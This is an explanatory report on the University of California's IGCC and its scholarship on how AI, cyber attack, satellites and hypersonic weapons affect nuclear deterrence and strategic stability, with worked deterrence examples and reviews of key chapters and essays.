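# The UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation on AI, emerging technology and nuclear stability

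## The institute, the weapons laboratories and the idea of strategic stability

The University of California Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) is a research network founded in 1983 and based at UC San Diego. It connects scholars on the university's campuses with the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories, which design American nuclear warheads. Its subjects range from trade rivalry to threats to democracy, and include whether new technology makes nuclear war more likely. The technologies are AI, cyber attack, satellites and the weapons that threaten them, quantum devices, and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. People with ties to IGCC have written a good deal about this, much of it in outside journals and books. They don't all agree, and IGCC takes no single position.

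### A bargain over the laboratories

The university began managing the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War and Livermore during the Korean War, and the arrangement has troubled some of its faculty for decades. When the management contract came up for renewal at the start of the 1980s, California's governor, Jerry Brown, wanted the university to stop managing the laboratories. He told his fellow regents, who govern the university, that they had neither the time nor the temperament to oversee bomb design, and he called the university "basically a cover" for laboratories that did as they liked. The regents voted 15 to 5 to continue. The Los Angeles Times, in *Regents Will Ask Selves*, dates the vote to 1980, while IGCC's history dates the dispute to 1981. Brown and the university's president, David Saxon, agreed that the university should consider a unit to study peace and security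 alongside the weapons work.

In March 1982 a special committee recommended creating IGCC. The committee wrote that the institute should study international situations serious enough to grow into a major war, above all a nuclear one.

*Remembering Herb York* (Olson, 2021) traces IGCC to Brown and Saxon's decision that the university should not help make nuclear weapons unless it also did more to prevent their use. The University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the University Committee on Research Policy on the University's Relations* (1996) described IGCC's funding as part of a bargain to win professors over to renewing the weapons laboratory contract, which then provided about half of IGCC's budget of roughly $2 million a year. Both accounts may well be true. The bargain had limited success with the faculty. In a ballot that followed a critical faculty report of 1989, 64.4% of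 4,791 voters favoured phasing the contracts out, but the regents renewed them.

IGCC's first director, from 1983 to 1989, was Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and then run Livermore from its opening in 1952, when the hydrogen bomb was among its projects. He later led the American side in talks on a nuclear test ban. York came to believe that there was "no such thing as a good nuclear weapons system". According to his daughter, whom Olson cites, he concluded that nobody can defend a population in the nuclear era, that the security dilemma has no technical solution, and that the only long-run hope is political. The Arms Control Association's *Herbert York (1921-2009)* gives his description of the dilemma, in which military power steadily rises while national security steadily falls.

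### Why better sensors can make both sides less safe

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack because the attack would fail or lead to unacceptable losses. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, described it similarly in IGCC's podcast interview *Nuclear Security in the 21st Century* (2026), and added that the threat has to be credible. Between nuclear powers, that credibility depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Mason argued that when two rivals both have this capability, their relationship is stable at almost any size of arsenal.

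The danger to a second strike comes from counterforce, which means targeting an opponent's military assets, above all its nuclear forces, instead of its cities (countervalue). Mason noted that counterforce has long been American policy because the law of armed conflict requires military targets. He added that very small arsenals push a country towards threatening cities, because that takes fewer weapons. There is therefore a humane case for counterforce, but a force that can hit launchers in retaliation can also hit them in a first strike.

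Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little reason to strike first in a confrontation (crisis stability) or to race for more weapons (arms-race stability). Both kinds depend on nuclear command and control, because launchers that survive an attack deter a rival only if orders can still reach them. Command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which leaders receive warning, make decisions and send orders to nuclear forces.

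In an invented example, Country A has 100 launchers with one warhead each. Country B can attack them first, and with its present sensors it expects to destroy 90%, leaving ten. B then buys better sensors, perhaps with software that picks mobile launchers out of satellite images, and the expected share rises to 99%. That is a gain of only nine percentage points, but the expected number of surviving launchers, which is what matters to B, falls from ten to one. If each launcher's fate is independent of the rest, B's chance of destroying all 100 rises from about 1 in 38,000 (0.9^100) to about 37% (0.99^100).

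Suppose that in a crisis B believes there is a probability *p* that A is about to fire everything and, as a simplification, that B cares only about how many warheads land on its own territory. If B waits, it expects 100 × *p* warheads. If B strikes first, it expects A to retaliate with its surviving warheads, ten with the old sensors or one with the new. Striking first therefore looks better than waiting once *p* exceeds 10% with the old sensors, or 1% with the new. A few alarming intelligence reports could push a nervous leader's estimate above 1%.

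A can make the same calculation. It could once expect to have ten warheads left to retaliate with after an attack. Now it can expect only one, which might malfunction or be stopped by a missile defence. So A has reasons to fire as soon as its radars report incoming missiles, to let officers below the national leader order a launch, or to strike first while it still has all 100. Each of these raises B's estimate of *p* and makes a false alarm more dangerous. If A instead builds more launchers, it needs 1,000 to expect ten survivors again, which will alarm B. This is York's dilemma, because B has improved its forces and may be in more danger than before.

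This calculation leaves out many factors, most of which favour caution. Many leaders would consider the loss of even one city unacceptable. B also has to trust the 99% figure, which it can't test without going to war. Sensor failures tend to occur together, since a decoy that fools the system once may fool it forty times. If B allows a 10% chance that the true share is still 90%, the number of launchers it should expect to survive rises from 1 to 1.9. IGCC's authors argue largely over how far real technology changes these numbers, and whether leaders would believe it had.

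Working out how many weapons each side needs is harder with three powers than with two. Mason explained that if the United States wants enough weapons to deter Russia and China at once, and Russia and China each want enough to deter the other two, no set of arsenals satisfies all three. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired, and China has declined to discuss limits while its arsenal is smaller than theirs.

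### The fellowship and its conferences

Much of IGCC's research on these questions comes from its Postdoctoral Fellowship in Technology and International Security, which it launched in 2021 with Livermore's Center for Global Security Research and Los Alamos's National Security and International Studies Office. Fellows spend two years in Washington, D.C., working on a book or another large publication. They also visit the laboratories, present their research there and hear from laboratory speakers. One aim, according to IGCC's *About the Postdoctoral Fellowship*, is to build up a group of younger researchers who know about the laboratories' work and take an interest in it.

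Each spring the fellows present their work at a conference, where an outside expert comments on each talk. They gave 21 talks between 2022 and 2025. Close to half concerned nuclear weapons, and none was about AI. Chioffi (2022), in *IGCC Postdoctoral Fellowship Hosts Culminating Conference in Washington, DC*, reported Do Young Lee's argument that returning American nuclear weapons to South Korea would be counterproductive. Chioffi (2023), in *2023 Fellows Conference Showcases New Research on Technology and International Security*, summarised Kyungwon Suh's talk on a dataset of crises in which states had used their nuclear-capable forces to send a signal, for instance by moving them or raising their alert. Suh found that such signals raise the risk of inadvertent escalation, in which actions make a conflict more severe without being meant to. The talks on technology tended to be about cyber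 or quantum topics. Ryan (2024), in *UC-National Labs Conference Explores How New Technologies are Changing International Security*, described Juljan Krause's comparison of American and Chinese quantum patents and Harry Oppenheimer's theory that a state gains power over people whose internet traffic runs through its networks. Ryan (2025), in *Talking Nukes, Quantum, and Innovation at IGCC's Postdoc Conference*, covered the 2025 programme, which had three talks on nuclear history and strategy and one on quantum networks.

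AI joined the agenda in April 2026, when it was the subject of two of the six talks at an IGCC postdoc conference. *Postdoc Conference Considers How Policymakers Will Tackle the Risks of Tomorrow* (2026) summarises both. Eunji Emily Kim showed how American states copy language from federal AI bills, so that their laws converge whichever party is in charge. Dominic Brennan, a nuclear engineer by training, spoke about AI in civil nuclear energy.

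In an interview with IGCC (2025), Brennan began with how engineers now design reactors. They set some parameters, simulate millions of options and use an algorithm to pick the best. They may not know what assumptions are built into the algorithm, particularly if somebody else wrote the code, and the shortcuts that speed up the simulations are usually but not always safe. Brennan divides the process into five stages at which an algorithmic choice can add or reduce risk: problem definition, decomposition, simulation, algorithm choice and final solution.

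In an invented example, a team designing a reactor core could go wrong at any of five stages. It might ask for the lowest fuel cost and forget to include a safety margin in the goal (problem definition). It might split the core into parts and optimise each alone, which hides how they affect one another (decomposition). Its simplified physics model might be accurate for ordinary designs but wrong for an unusual one that the search finds (simulation). The search method might settle on the first decent answer (algorithm choice), and the engineers might accept the chosen design without asking why it scored best (final solution). Brennan intends the scheme to help AI developers, engineers and officials talk to one another. Brennan's subject is power stations, though one could easily apply the five stages to software that sorts warnings of attack.

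In the 2026 talk that bears most directly on stability, which was not about AI, Jung Jae Kwon asked whether a nuclear-armed South Korea could reach a stable balance with the North. Kwon found some elements of stable deterrence but expected recurring crises, partly because of entanglement, where conventional and nuclear forces are so mixed that a strike on one threatens the other. Sarah Bidgood found that leaders turned to restraint after near-disasters such as the Cuban Missile Crisis if they already believed in arms control, which challenges the common belief that such crises scared leaders into it. If she is right, a frightening incident with a new technology would not by itself lead governments to negotiate.

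Brennan, Kim, Kwon and Adi Rao, who works on forecasting rare international events, stayed on in September 2026. The institute named two new fellows: Beenish Pervaiz, who studies why regional nuclear arsenals grow, and Cheyenne Black, who studies how the United States governs space (IGCC, 2026).

### How much of the AI work concerns nuclear weapons

Very little of what IGCC publishes under the heading of AI deals with nuclear issues. In July 2026 the *Future of AI* collection on its website held nine items, and none mentioned the subject in its title. Four were about China's AI industry and research, and the others included pieces on regulation, authoritarian influence over AI and a United Nations resolution.

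Two of the nine seemed more likely than the rest to discuss military matters. In *How Will the U.S. Meet the Rising Challenge of Artificial Intelligence?*, Lee and Cheung (2021) summarised a forum of officials, officers and executives. James Lee was then a postdoctoral researcher at IGCC and Tai Ming Cheung was its director. The full text, titled *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on National Security* (IGCC, 2021), is mainly about buying AI for military use. Participants wanted faster procurement, more tolerance of failure and easier trade with close allies, and they recommended starting with back-office jobs such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance. They expected AI to "enhance, not replace" human decisions. Nuclear weapons appear once, in a list of Cold War engineering achievements.

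The other is a podcast, IGCC's *How Should We Regulate Rapidly Changing AI Technologies?* (2024), with Robert Trager, an Oxford scholar of AI governance and longtime IGCC affiliate. Trager proposed international safety standards, a duty to report the training of very large models, and a body to audit national regulators, like the one in civil aviation. He worried about AI that helps people make cyber or biological weapons. But his proposals covered the civilian sector, and he mentioned nuclear technology only as a comparison, an earlier invention that private companies had not dominated as they dominate AI.

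The work that connects AI to nuclear weapons is outside the collection. It includes a book on emerging technology that Neil Narang, now IGCC's co-director, edited with Todd Sechser and Caitlin Talmadge; a project on perceived technological advantage by Krause, Peh and Spenser Warren; and Mason's podcast remarks on AI, cyber attack and space.

### Whether IGCC is too close to the laboratories

IGCC grew out of a dispute about the weapons laboratories, and some of the laboratories' senior people now have roles in it. Narang directs the fellowship and co-directs IGCC, and an organisation chart from UC National Laboratories (2025) lists him as interim associate vice president of the university office that oversees the laboratories. He has also advised the office of the Los Alamos director, Mason, who became a senior fellow of IGCC in spring 2026 (IGCC, 2026). According to Narang, quoted by Chioffi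 (2023), laboratory officials helped to conceive the fellowship and "handpicked the fellows". John Scott, a member of its executive committee, heads the Los Alamos division that does the physics of weapon design.

All of this is more likely to affect which questions get asked, and who gets two years to work on them, than to distort the answers. A scholar who thinks the laboratories themselves drive arms races, as the Berkeley physicist Charles Schwartz argued in the 1980s, might not apply or might not be accepted. None of this shows that anyone distorted a finding.

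However, IGCC keeps inviting people who have objected to the arrangement. Brown, who had tried to end it, appeared with Scott in IGCC's *Stepping Back from the Nuclear Brink* (2024). When the contract came up again after Brown's defeat, John Holdren told the Los Angeles Times that the university "doesn't manage at all" and only gives a false impression of control. He later gave IGCC's annual York lecture and commented on a fellow's paper at the 2023 conference. The fellows' own results do not strengthen the case for nuclear weapons either, as Suh's work on signals and Lee's and Kwon's work on Korea show.

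York's ideas still come up at IGCC too. When Mason came on the podcast, the host, Lindsay Shingler, read him York's line that there are no good nuclear weapons systems. Mason replied that some are well designed and others badly designed, and that York's two careers, making weapons and arguing for their control, belonged together. Shingler also asked whether deterrence leads to endless escalation. Mason thought not, since the Cold War rivals eventually agreed to cap their spending. These were fair questions, and IGCC asked them in public of the head of a laboratory that helps pay for its fellowship. But the laboratories' officials have also had a vote on who becomes a fellow, an influence that a podcast guest lacks.

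## The edited volume on whether new technology causes instability

In September 2019 the *Journal of Strategic Studies* devoted an issue to emerging technologies, meaning those with military uses that armed forces do not yet widely field. *Emerging Technologies and International Stability* (Sechser, Narang and Talmadge, 2022), a Routledge book, reprinted the issue's six articles and three others from the same journal. The book's link to IGCC is Neil Narang, who was a senior research scholar there when the issue came out and research director by the time of the book. Most of the other contributors had no evident tie to the institute. Erik Gartzke, who wrote the chapter on remotely piloted vehicles, is a professor at UC San Diego, IGCC's home campus, but that does not by itself mean he held a post at IGCC.

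### Why the editors distrust predictions

In *Article Review 137*, written for the scholarly network H-Diplo, Grauer (2020) read the special issue as a rebuttal of many analysts' expectation that AI, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles would set off arms races and tempt states to strike first.

The editors broaden the idea of stability by adding wartime stability to arms-race stability (which they call peacetime stability) and crisis stability. Wartime stability exists when neither side in an ongoing war has reason to escalate it. They also consider conventional weapons, not just nuclear ones. This broader view matters because the same weapon can strengthen one kind of stability and weaken another. An accurate long-range conventional missile might keep a losing government from using nuclear weapons, which helps wartime stability, but also give its owner a reason to shoot first in a crisis.

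They then turn to history and observe, in a passage that Grauer quotes, that "very few technologies fundamentally reshape the dynamics of international conflict", so anyone who predicts a revolution from the latest device is predicting something that has rarely happened. Even a technology that does matter is likely to have mixed or contradictory effects, and a single forecast of danger will miss some of them. This argument is incomplete, because nuclear weapons were one of the few exceptions, and knowing that revolutions are rare doesn't help much in identifying the next one.

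Most of the conditions under which technology does matter come from the individual chapters, and many depend on what governments choose to do. Tristan Volpe wrote about 3D printing, which could make parts for a nuclear weapon or for a power station. A state with these printers can show that its purpose is peaceful by accepting intrusive inspections or buying critical components abroad, but it will alarm its neighbours if it does neither. Heather Williams thought that rivals could agree on limits for hypersonic glide vehicles if the limits were flexible and did not impose the same cap on everyone.

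### Which came first in the Cold War, the weapon or the decision

Plans to escalate should come after new weapons if the weapons cause escalation, but they can come first if leaders' aims cause it. In her chapter, *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, Caitlin Talmadge (2019) examined three Cold War cases and found little sign that technology was an independent, primary cause of escalation that states would otherwise have avoided.

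South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, a review of her article, describes the clearest of them. In 1954 NATO adopted MC 48, a strategy based on massive nuclear retaliation, although the means of carrying it out were still rudimentary. By the time the technology had improved enough to make the plan feasible, policymakers were becoming more cautious about escalation.

Talmadge therefore calls technology an intervening variable, meaning that it comes between a cause and its effect. Leaders want the option to escalate, they look for weapons that provide it, and the weapons then speed up a process that began in politics. But an intervening variable can still be necessary to the outcome, in which case removing it would prevent the outcome. Since no Cold War crisis ended in nuclear use, the cases are better evidence of what governments planned and feared than of how a war would have gone.

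She also accepts that technology plays a larger part in inadvertent escalation, particularly where it makes leaders think they would gain by moving first. A review in South Asian Voices applied the framework to India and Pakistan and found that it mostly fits. Pakistan's operation at Kargil in 1999 followed a plan that predated its nuclear tests. India bombed mainland Pakistan in 2019 without Rafale fighters, though its prime minister later regretted not having them. But the two countries share a contested border, and the weaker one may see any improvement in the other's forces as preparation for a first strike. The reviewer gave India's S-400 air defences and its nuclear-armed submarine *Arihant* as examples, and concluded that technology may have more independent influence there than it had between Washington and Moscow.

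### Dependence on a network

In the chapter *The capability/vulnerability paradox and military revolutions*, Jacquelyn Schneider argues that the design of a military force creates instability when a state depends heavily on a new capability that its opponent can attack.

Suppose country A's army has a fighting strength of 100. A data network raises that to 300, but the army's officers gradually stop practising the older methods, so its strength would fall to 50 if the network failed. Country B's army has a strength of 90. B loses badly if A's network is working, but wins by 90 to 50 if it disables the network first. A knows this, so in a crisis it has a reason to attack B's hackers and missiles before B can use them. The National Interest's *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox* describes the same two incentives, in which the digital power is a tempting target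 and its fear of being attacked may lead it to strike first.

The trouble in this example begins when A loses its old skills. If A had kept them, losing the network would have returned its strength to 100, and B would still have lost. Schneider made this distinction between digitally enhanced and digitally dependent forces in an earlier report for the think tank CNAS (2016). The layout of the network also matters. If A spread it over many sites, so that a surprise attack lowered A's strength only to 275, B would gain nothing by attacking first. Grauer summarises Schneider's conclusion in similar terms, saying that centralised systems make crises unstable and diffuse ones calm them. The remedy is therefore a choice, as the editors would expect. But Schneider thought that the information revolution was moving in the dangerous direction, towards more centralisation and more dependence on data.

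### Speed and autonomous weapons

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote the chapter "When speed kills" about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In a talk on the same research, GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he applied it to arms races, crises and escalation in war.

Machines can react faster than people, so a force that automates may win or lose a battle sooner. According to *Risky Business*, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's account of Horowitz's views, leaders who fear a defeat too quick for them to respond to might automate their own ability to strike first. A purely conventional weapon could therefore change how a country handles its nuclear forces.

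Horowitz also saw reasons for commanders to hold back. They may doubt that their own weapons will work, and they can't see how an opponent has programmed the machines that would respond. The same uncertainty makes arms control difficult, because it is hard to write binding limits on a capability that nobody yet understands. It could also start an arms race if fear of what rivals are building outweighs officers' unease about unproven systems. According to Grauer, Horowitz expected little disruption of peacetime stability in the short term and was less sure about the long term. That seems right, partly because unreliable weapons give officers a reason to hesitate, and that reason will weaken as the weapons improve.

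### When more investment helps the attacker

The other chapters are about the effects of a new kind of weapon. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), then at Oxford, instead asked what happens when both sides have more of what they already had. They treated the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, as something that changes with the level of investment.

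Their main cyber example concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker makes an effort A and the defender an effort D, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the two sides search independently. The expected number of zero-days is then:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. The results for a system with ten flaws are as follows.

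| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker's effort is equal | Zero-days if the attacker's effort is double |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If both sides search equally hard, the attacker does best when each finds half the flaws. Up to that point, extra searching by both sides mostly turns up flaws the other has missed. Beyond it, the attacker increasingly finds flaws the defender has already found. Once the defender has found all ten, even an attacker with twice the resources gains nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

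They found the same pattern in ground invasions. Small armies leave gaps in a long front, and an attacker can mass its troops against one of them. As armies grow, the defender can fill the front, and it has the edge wherever it is present in strength. The pattern appears whenever a defender can beat an attack at each point it fully covers and has the resources to cover every point.

Missile defence fails the second test. Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each attacking missile, each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets through hits. On average, ten attacking missiles produce two hits and a hundred produce twenty. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a defender could ever fill the sky with interceptors, since they would get in each other's way. Their example was a warship, but if the same holds for nuclear missiles aimed at a country, then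 a race between missiles and interceptors favours the attacker. That would protect each side's ability to retaliate, so an advantage for the offence would make deterrence more secure. Garfinkel and Dafoe took no position on whether such an advantage makes war more likely.

The model is relevant to AI because a better tool for finding flaws works like more effort on both sides. In 2019 people could still find flaws that automated tools missed, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expected progress to help attackers first and defenders later. But they added that highly optimised tools might tend to find the same flaws as each other, which would favour the defender from the start.

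Two of the model's simplifications favour the defender. It assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, but real software changes constantly, and the authors say that defenders must outpace these changes for the long-run result to hold. It also counts a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, although many organisations take months to install a fix. The advantage could therefore shift to the defender later than the table suggests, or not at all for equipment that its owners rarely update.

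### Do the chapters support the conclusion?

Grauer admired the collection and concluded from it that the dire predictions "are not justified". The chapters support a weaker conclusion. Talmadge's evidence supports Grauer's view for deliberate escalation, and Williams and Volpe describe ways to avoid the dangers, which governments may or may not use. Schneider identified a real incentive to strike first, and Horowitz left open what would happen in the long run.

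His own criticisms support the same conclusion. Some contributors define strategic stability in two parts, others in three, and one chapter doesn't define it, so their results can't simply be combined. If a treaty on hypersonic weapons reduced tensions in peacetime and crises but the weapons still encouraged escalation in war, it would be unclear whether stability had risen or fallen.

Grauer also objected that the chapters mostly consider one technology at a time. This can understate the risk. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that automated tools give attackers a temporary lead in finding flaws, and Schneider feared that armed forces were becoming more dependent on centralised networks. If both are right, the incentive to strike first is stronger than one would expect from either chapter alone. Grauer's last complaint was that several of the models assume well-informed, rational leaders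 and leave out domestic politics and human error.

### Kroenig's objection

In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021), Matthew Kroenig, a professor at Georgetown University and a director at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, complained that scholars write about generic states with mirror-image rivals and rarely name real countries. He compared technology to fire, which both bakers and arsonists use, and argued that what matters is who has it.

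Kroenig argued that the United States and its allies want to preserve the present international order, while Russia and China want to revise it. Better weapons in American or allied hands would therefore reinforce that order. But if a new weapon made Russia or China think it could seize a neighbour's territory before help arrived, it might try, and a regional war could then turn nuclear. He noted that Moscow had started 13 of the 17 crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. By this reasoning, a technology that shifts the local balance in Eastern Europe or Asia could threaten nuclear stability even if it doesn't affect nuclear forces. Kroenig recommended that democracies invest more, deny the technology to Russia and China, and use arms control to keep their lead.

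He also rejected the "use it or lose it" reasoning behind many fears of a first strike. A leader who fears losing a nuclear arsenal has options besides firing it or waiting to be disarmed, and starting a nuclear war is the worst option. This is a fair correction to calculations like the one with countries A and B in the previous section, where B could only strike or wait. It is a weaker answer to concerns about accidents, which looser launch procedures make more likely even if no one chooses war.

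Kroenig listed Talmadge among the scholars who worry about technology, although her main finding, that political aims come before weapons, is close to his own. He adds the question of whose aims matter. His argument is weakest where it relies on Washington's intentions, because stability also depends on what rivals believe. He found it extremely difficult to imagine the United States using a new advantage to attack Russia or China. Officials in Beijing may find it easier, and they have to plan for American capabilities that could outlast any one president's intentions. Kroenig also relied on a theory of war in which rapid shifts in power are dangerous, and a sudden American lead would be such a shift.

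### What the 2026 essays keep and revise

In spring 2026, the *Texas National Security Review* published another set of essays on the subject, with Horowitz and Schneider among the authors. In *Introduction*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) use a definition of emerging technology close to the one in the 2019 issue and agree with its editors that the same device can help or harm. It might help, they write, by letting defenders deceive an attacker's sensors or replace a few large satellites with many small ones. But they call their authors "collectively pessimistic in the short to medium term", a view quite different from the rebuttal that Grauer found in 2019.

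Psychology accounts for much of the change. Classic deterrence theory assumes that leaders weigh costs and benefits, with small, random errors. Trinkunas and Lin draw on later research which found that the errors are large and systematic, and that people under time pressure rely on mental shortcuts. A technology that shortens the time for a decision can therefore be dangerous even if it doesn't change the military balance. This partly addresses Grauer's complaint about human error. Trinkunas and Lin also consider technologies in combination, such as AI-assisted surveillance used with stealthy drones and very fast missiles against mobile nuclear launchers.

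The newer essays could draw on evidence from the war in Ukraine that was unavailable in 2019. Russia has used hypersonic missiles and cyber weapons there, and Ukraine has used drones to attack the Russian fleet and oil industry. None of this had led to nuclear use when those essays were written, which fits the 2019 editors' scepticism better than the newer essays' pessimism. Still, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the war is weak evidence about two nuclear powers that each fear a disarming strike.

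Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, keeps the earlier article's argument about speed. He writes that fear of a rapid conventional defeat could lead governments to launch on warning of an attack or to let lower commanders order a launch. He adds an account of how trust in a technology changes over time. Between the two articles, from 2022 to 2024, Horowitz worked on emerging capabilities in the Pentagon.

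At first people trust a new system more than it deserves. Horowitz cites an experiment in which participants monitoring a task did worse with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when other, fully valid information contradicted it. Disappointment then produces a trust gap, in which the technology is better than people think. Horowitz's example is the American Civil War, when Union generals kept using muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. With experience, people learn to trust the technology about as much as its performance warrants. Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous for nuclear stability, but a military that distrusts a good warning system may also fail to catch a false alarm.

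Horowitz acknowledges that the stages are a sketch. Some products never go through a period of hype, and he concedes that there is not yet enough evidence to settle how AI will affect nuclear risk. His other main claim, which would eventually be easier to check, is that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. He had already made this point in a talk summarised by NSI, a research company. By this reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than the United States. Horowitz suspects that autocrats would also be more tempted, because machines can't mutiny, though autocrats may also dislike handing control to a machine.

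This is close to Kroenig's view that it matters who has the technology, but it implies a different policy. If insecure states take the greatest risks with AI, American advances that make Russia or China doubt their ability to retaliate could push them towards the automation that Americans fear.

Horowitz is not convinced that AI will weaken that ability very soon. To destroy a country's mobile launchers, an attacker has to track all of them at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move, while the defender is trying to hide them. Finding submarines would take better software, better batteries and a vast number of quiet, long-lasting sensors. In the invented case of the 100 launchers, this is a reason to doubt that B would ever get from 90% to 99%.

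He recommends agreements that fall short of formal arms control. One would keep a human in the loop for any nuclear launch. Another, modelled on the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, would have governments share information about deployed autonomous systems, so that a rival is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. He acknowledges that a state afraid of losing its leaders in a sudden strike has the most to gain from an automatic trigger, and so the least reason to sign.

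## AI, cyber attack and space attack in nuclear command and control

An attacker might target Country A's command system instead of its 100 launchers, by breaking into the system's computers or disabling its satellites. With AI, the worry is that governments will let software decide whether to launch, or influence that decision without anyone noticing.

### Why a hidden intrusion is worse than a visible one

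Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argued in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that cyber operations against nuclear command make war more likely because they are secret. They were otherwise sceptical about cyberwar, which they thought mostly made strong states a little stronger. The *Journal of Cybersecurity* published the paper in 2017. Erik Gartzke was at UC San Diego and Jon Lindsay at the University of Toronto, and the paper lists no IGCC post for either.

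Their argument starts from a theory of why wars happen. If two rivals agree on how a war would end, they can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may fight if they disagree about the outcome, and they often disagree because each side hides its strength. Most weapons lose value once the enemy knows about them, but nuclear weapons lose little, because an enemy who knows all about a missile still can't count on stopping it. Soviet leaders could therefore parade their missiles through Red Square without making them much less useful.

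If a state describes a planned cyber attack in enough detail for the target to believe it, the target also learns how to block it. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery.

In an invented example, A and B both claim an island worth 10 points to A. A would win a war over it, but would lose 100 points if B's nuclear missiles got through. Both sides put the chance of that at 50%, so A expects to lose 50 points to gain 10 and will back down. B knows this and refuses to compromise. Then A secretly breaks into B's command network and cuts the chance to 5%. A's expected loss is now 5 points, less than the island is worth, so A stands firm too. B still thinks the chance is 50%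 and expects A to give way. Neither side backs down, and they go to war. B would have given up the island if it had known about the break-in, but A can't reveal it, because B would then repair the network and the chance would return to 50%.

Most earlier writers worried that a target that noticed an intrusion might fire before it lost the ability to. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that danger but point out that a target that learns it is weaker than it thought may also become more willing to compromise. Their predictions for a crisis depend on whether there is an intrusion, whether the target detects it, and whether the target can fix the damage.

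| What the target detects | No real intrusion | A real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stable deterrence | High risk of war |
| An intrusion it can't fix | The rival can bluff, or the target may rush to fire | The rival can extract concessions, or the target may rush to fire |
| An intrusion it fixes | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

The middle column includes false alarms, which a rival might cause on purpose. Gartzke and Lindsay thought the high risk of war was most likely to arise between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state can probably get into the weaker one's networks, the weaker one may not notice, and disarming a state with only a few warheads looks achievable. American skill at hacking helps protect American networks but would make such a crisis more dangerous.

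The premise about openness needs some qualification, because nuclear powers show roughly what they have but hide where much of it is, especially their submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay concede that this makes the balance harder to judge. Their evidence that states would attempt such an intrusion is also thin. It includes CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet command before a strike, which came to light through documents an East German intelligence officer obtained. Gartzke and Lindsay describe the danger as a slight increase in a still minuscule risk. Lindsay (2019) later wrote that the difficulty of gaining covert control over nuclear command "cannot be overstated".

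Gartzke and Lindsay saw little hope for a treaty, since nobody could verify a ban on operations that work only in secret. They wanted the president and the defence secretary to understand and approve any such operation. They also wanted nuclear powers to use several kinds of equipment and communication links, so that one hidden flaw could not disable everything, and to let rivals know they had done so.

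### Satellites, and how sure an attacker would have to be

Destroying a satellite is hard to hide, so the victim would not go on overrating its forces as B did, but it might misread the attack. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, cites China's 2007 and India's 2019 anti-satellite launches as signs of this risk, particularly where nuclear and conventional warning systems are mixed. An attacker might blind a satellite to hinder a conventional air campaign, and the victim, which also relies on the satellite to detect nuclear missiles, might think a nuclear strike had begun. Jamming or hacking a satellite might be easier to hide, which would raise the problem of the island again.

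Thom Mason, the Los Alamos director and IGCC senior fellow, discussed cyber and space attacks on IGCC's podcast. He said that American forces, including nuclear forces, rely heavily on satellites, that Russia's probably rely on them less, and that China's reliance is growing. A rival that disabled American satellites, or disrupted the American response with a cyber attack, might think it had gained some freedom to act, but Mason said it would have to consider how confident it was that the attack would work.

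In the island example, suppose A is only 80% sure that its intrusion works. The chance that B's missiles get through is then 14% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%), so A expects to lose 14 points and backs down after all. It would stand firm only if it were at least about 89% sure. If A stood to lose 1,000 points from the missiles instead of 100, even certainty would not be enough, because the remaining 5% chance that they get through would mean an expected loss of 50 points. Mason similarly said that nuclear weapons deter because of their horrific effect on people.

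This is a good reason to doubt that a sensible government would gamble on such an attack. It is less reassuring about B, which doesn't know there is anything to calculate. A's confidence could also be misplaced, since it can't fully test the intrusion without risking discovery.

### Would a leader hand over the launch decision?

The podcast's host, Lindsay Shingler, asked Mason what role AI should have in nuclear command and early warning. He said the laboratories have no part in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that he didn't think any decision-maker in any country would delegate that choice to AI. He expected AI to be a "very capable assistant" that provides information while people make the judgments.

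AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives several reasons to agree with him. Elected leaders trust their own judgment and would face public outrage if they gave this decision away. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. Armed forces also have less use for AI here than in conventional war, because nuclear targets are usually large and chosen in advance, whereas conventional forces have to find and hit thousands of moving targets. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

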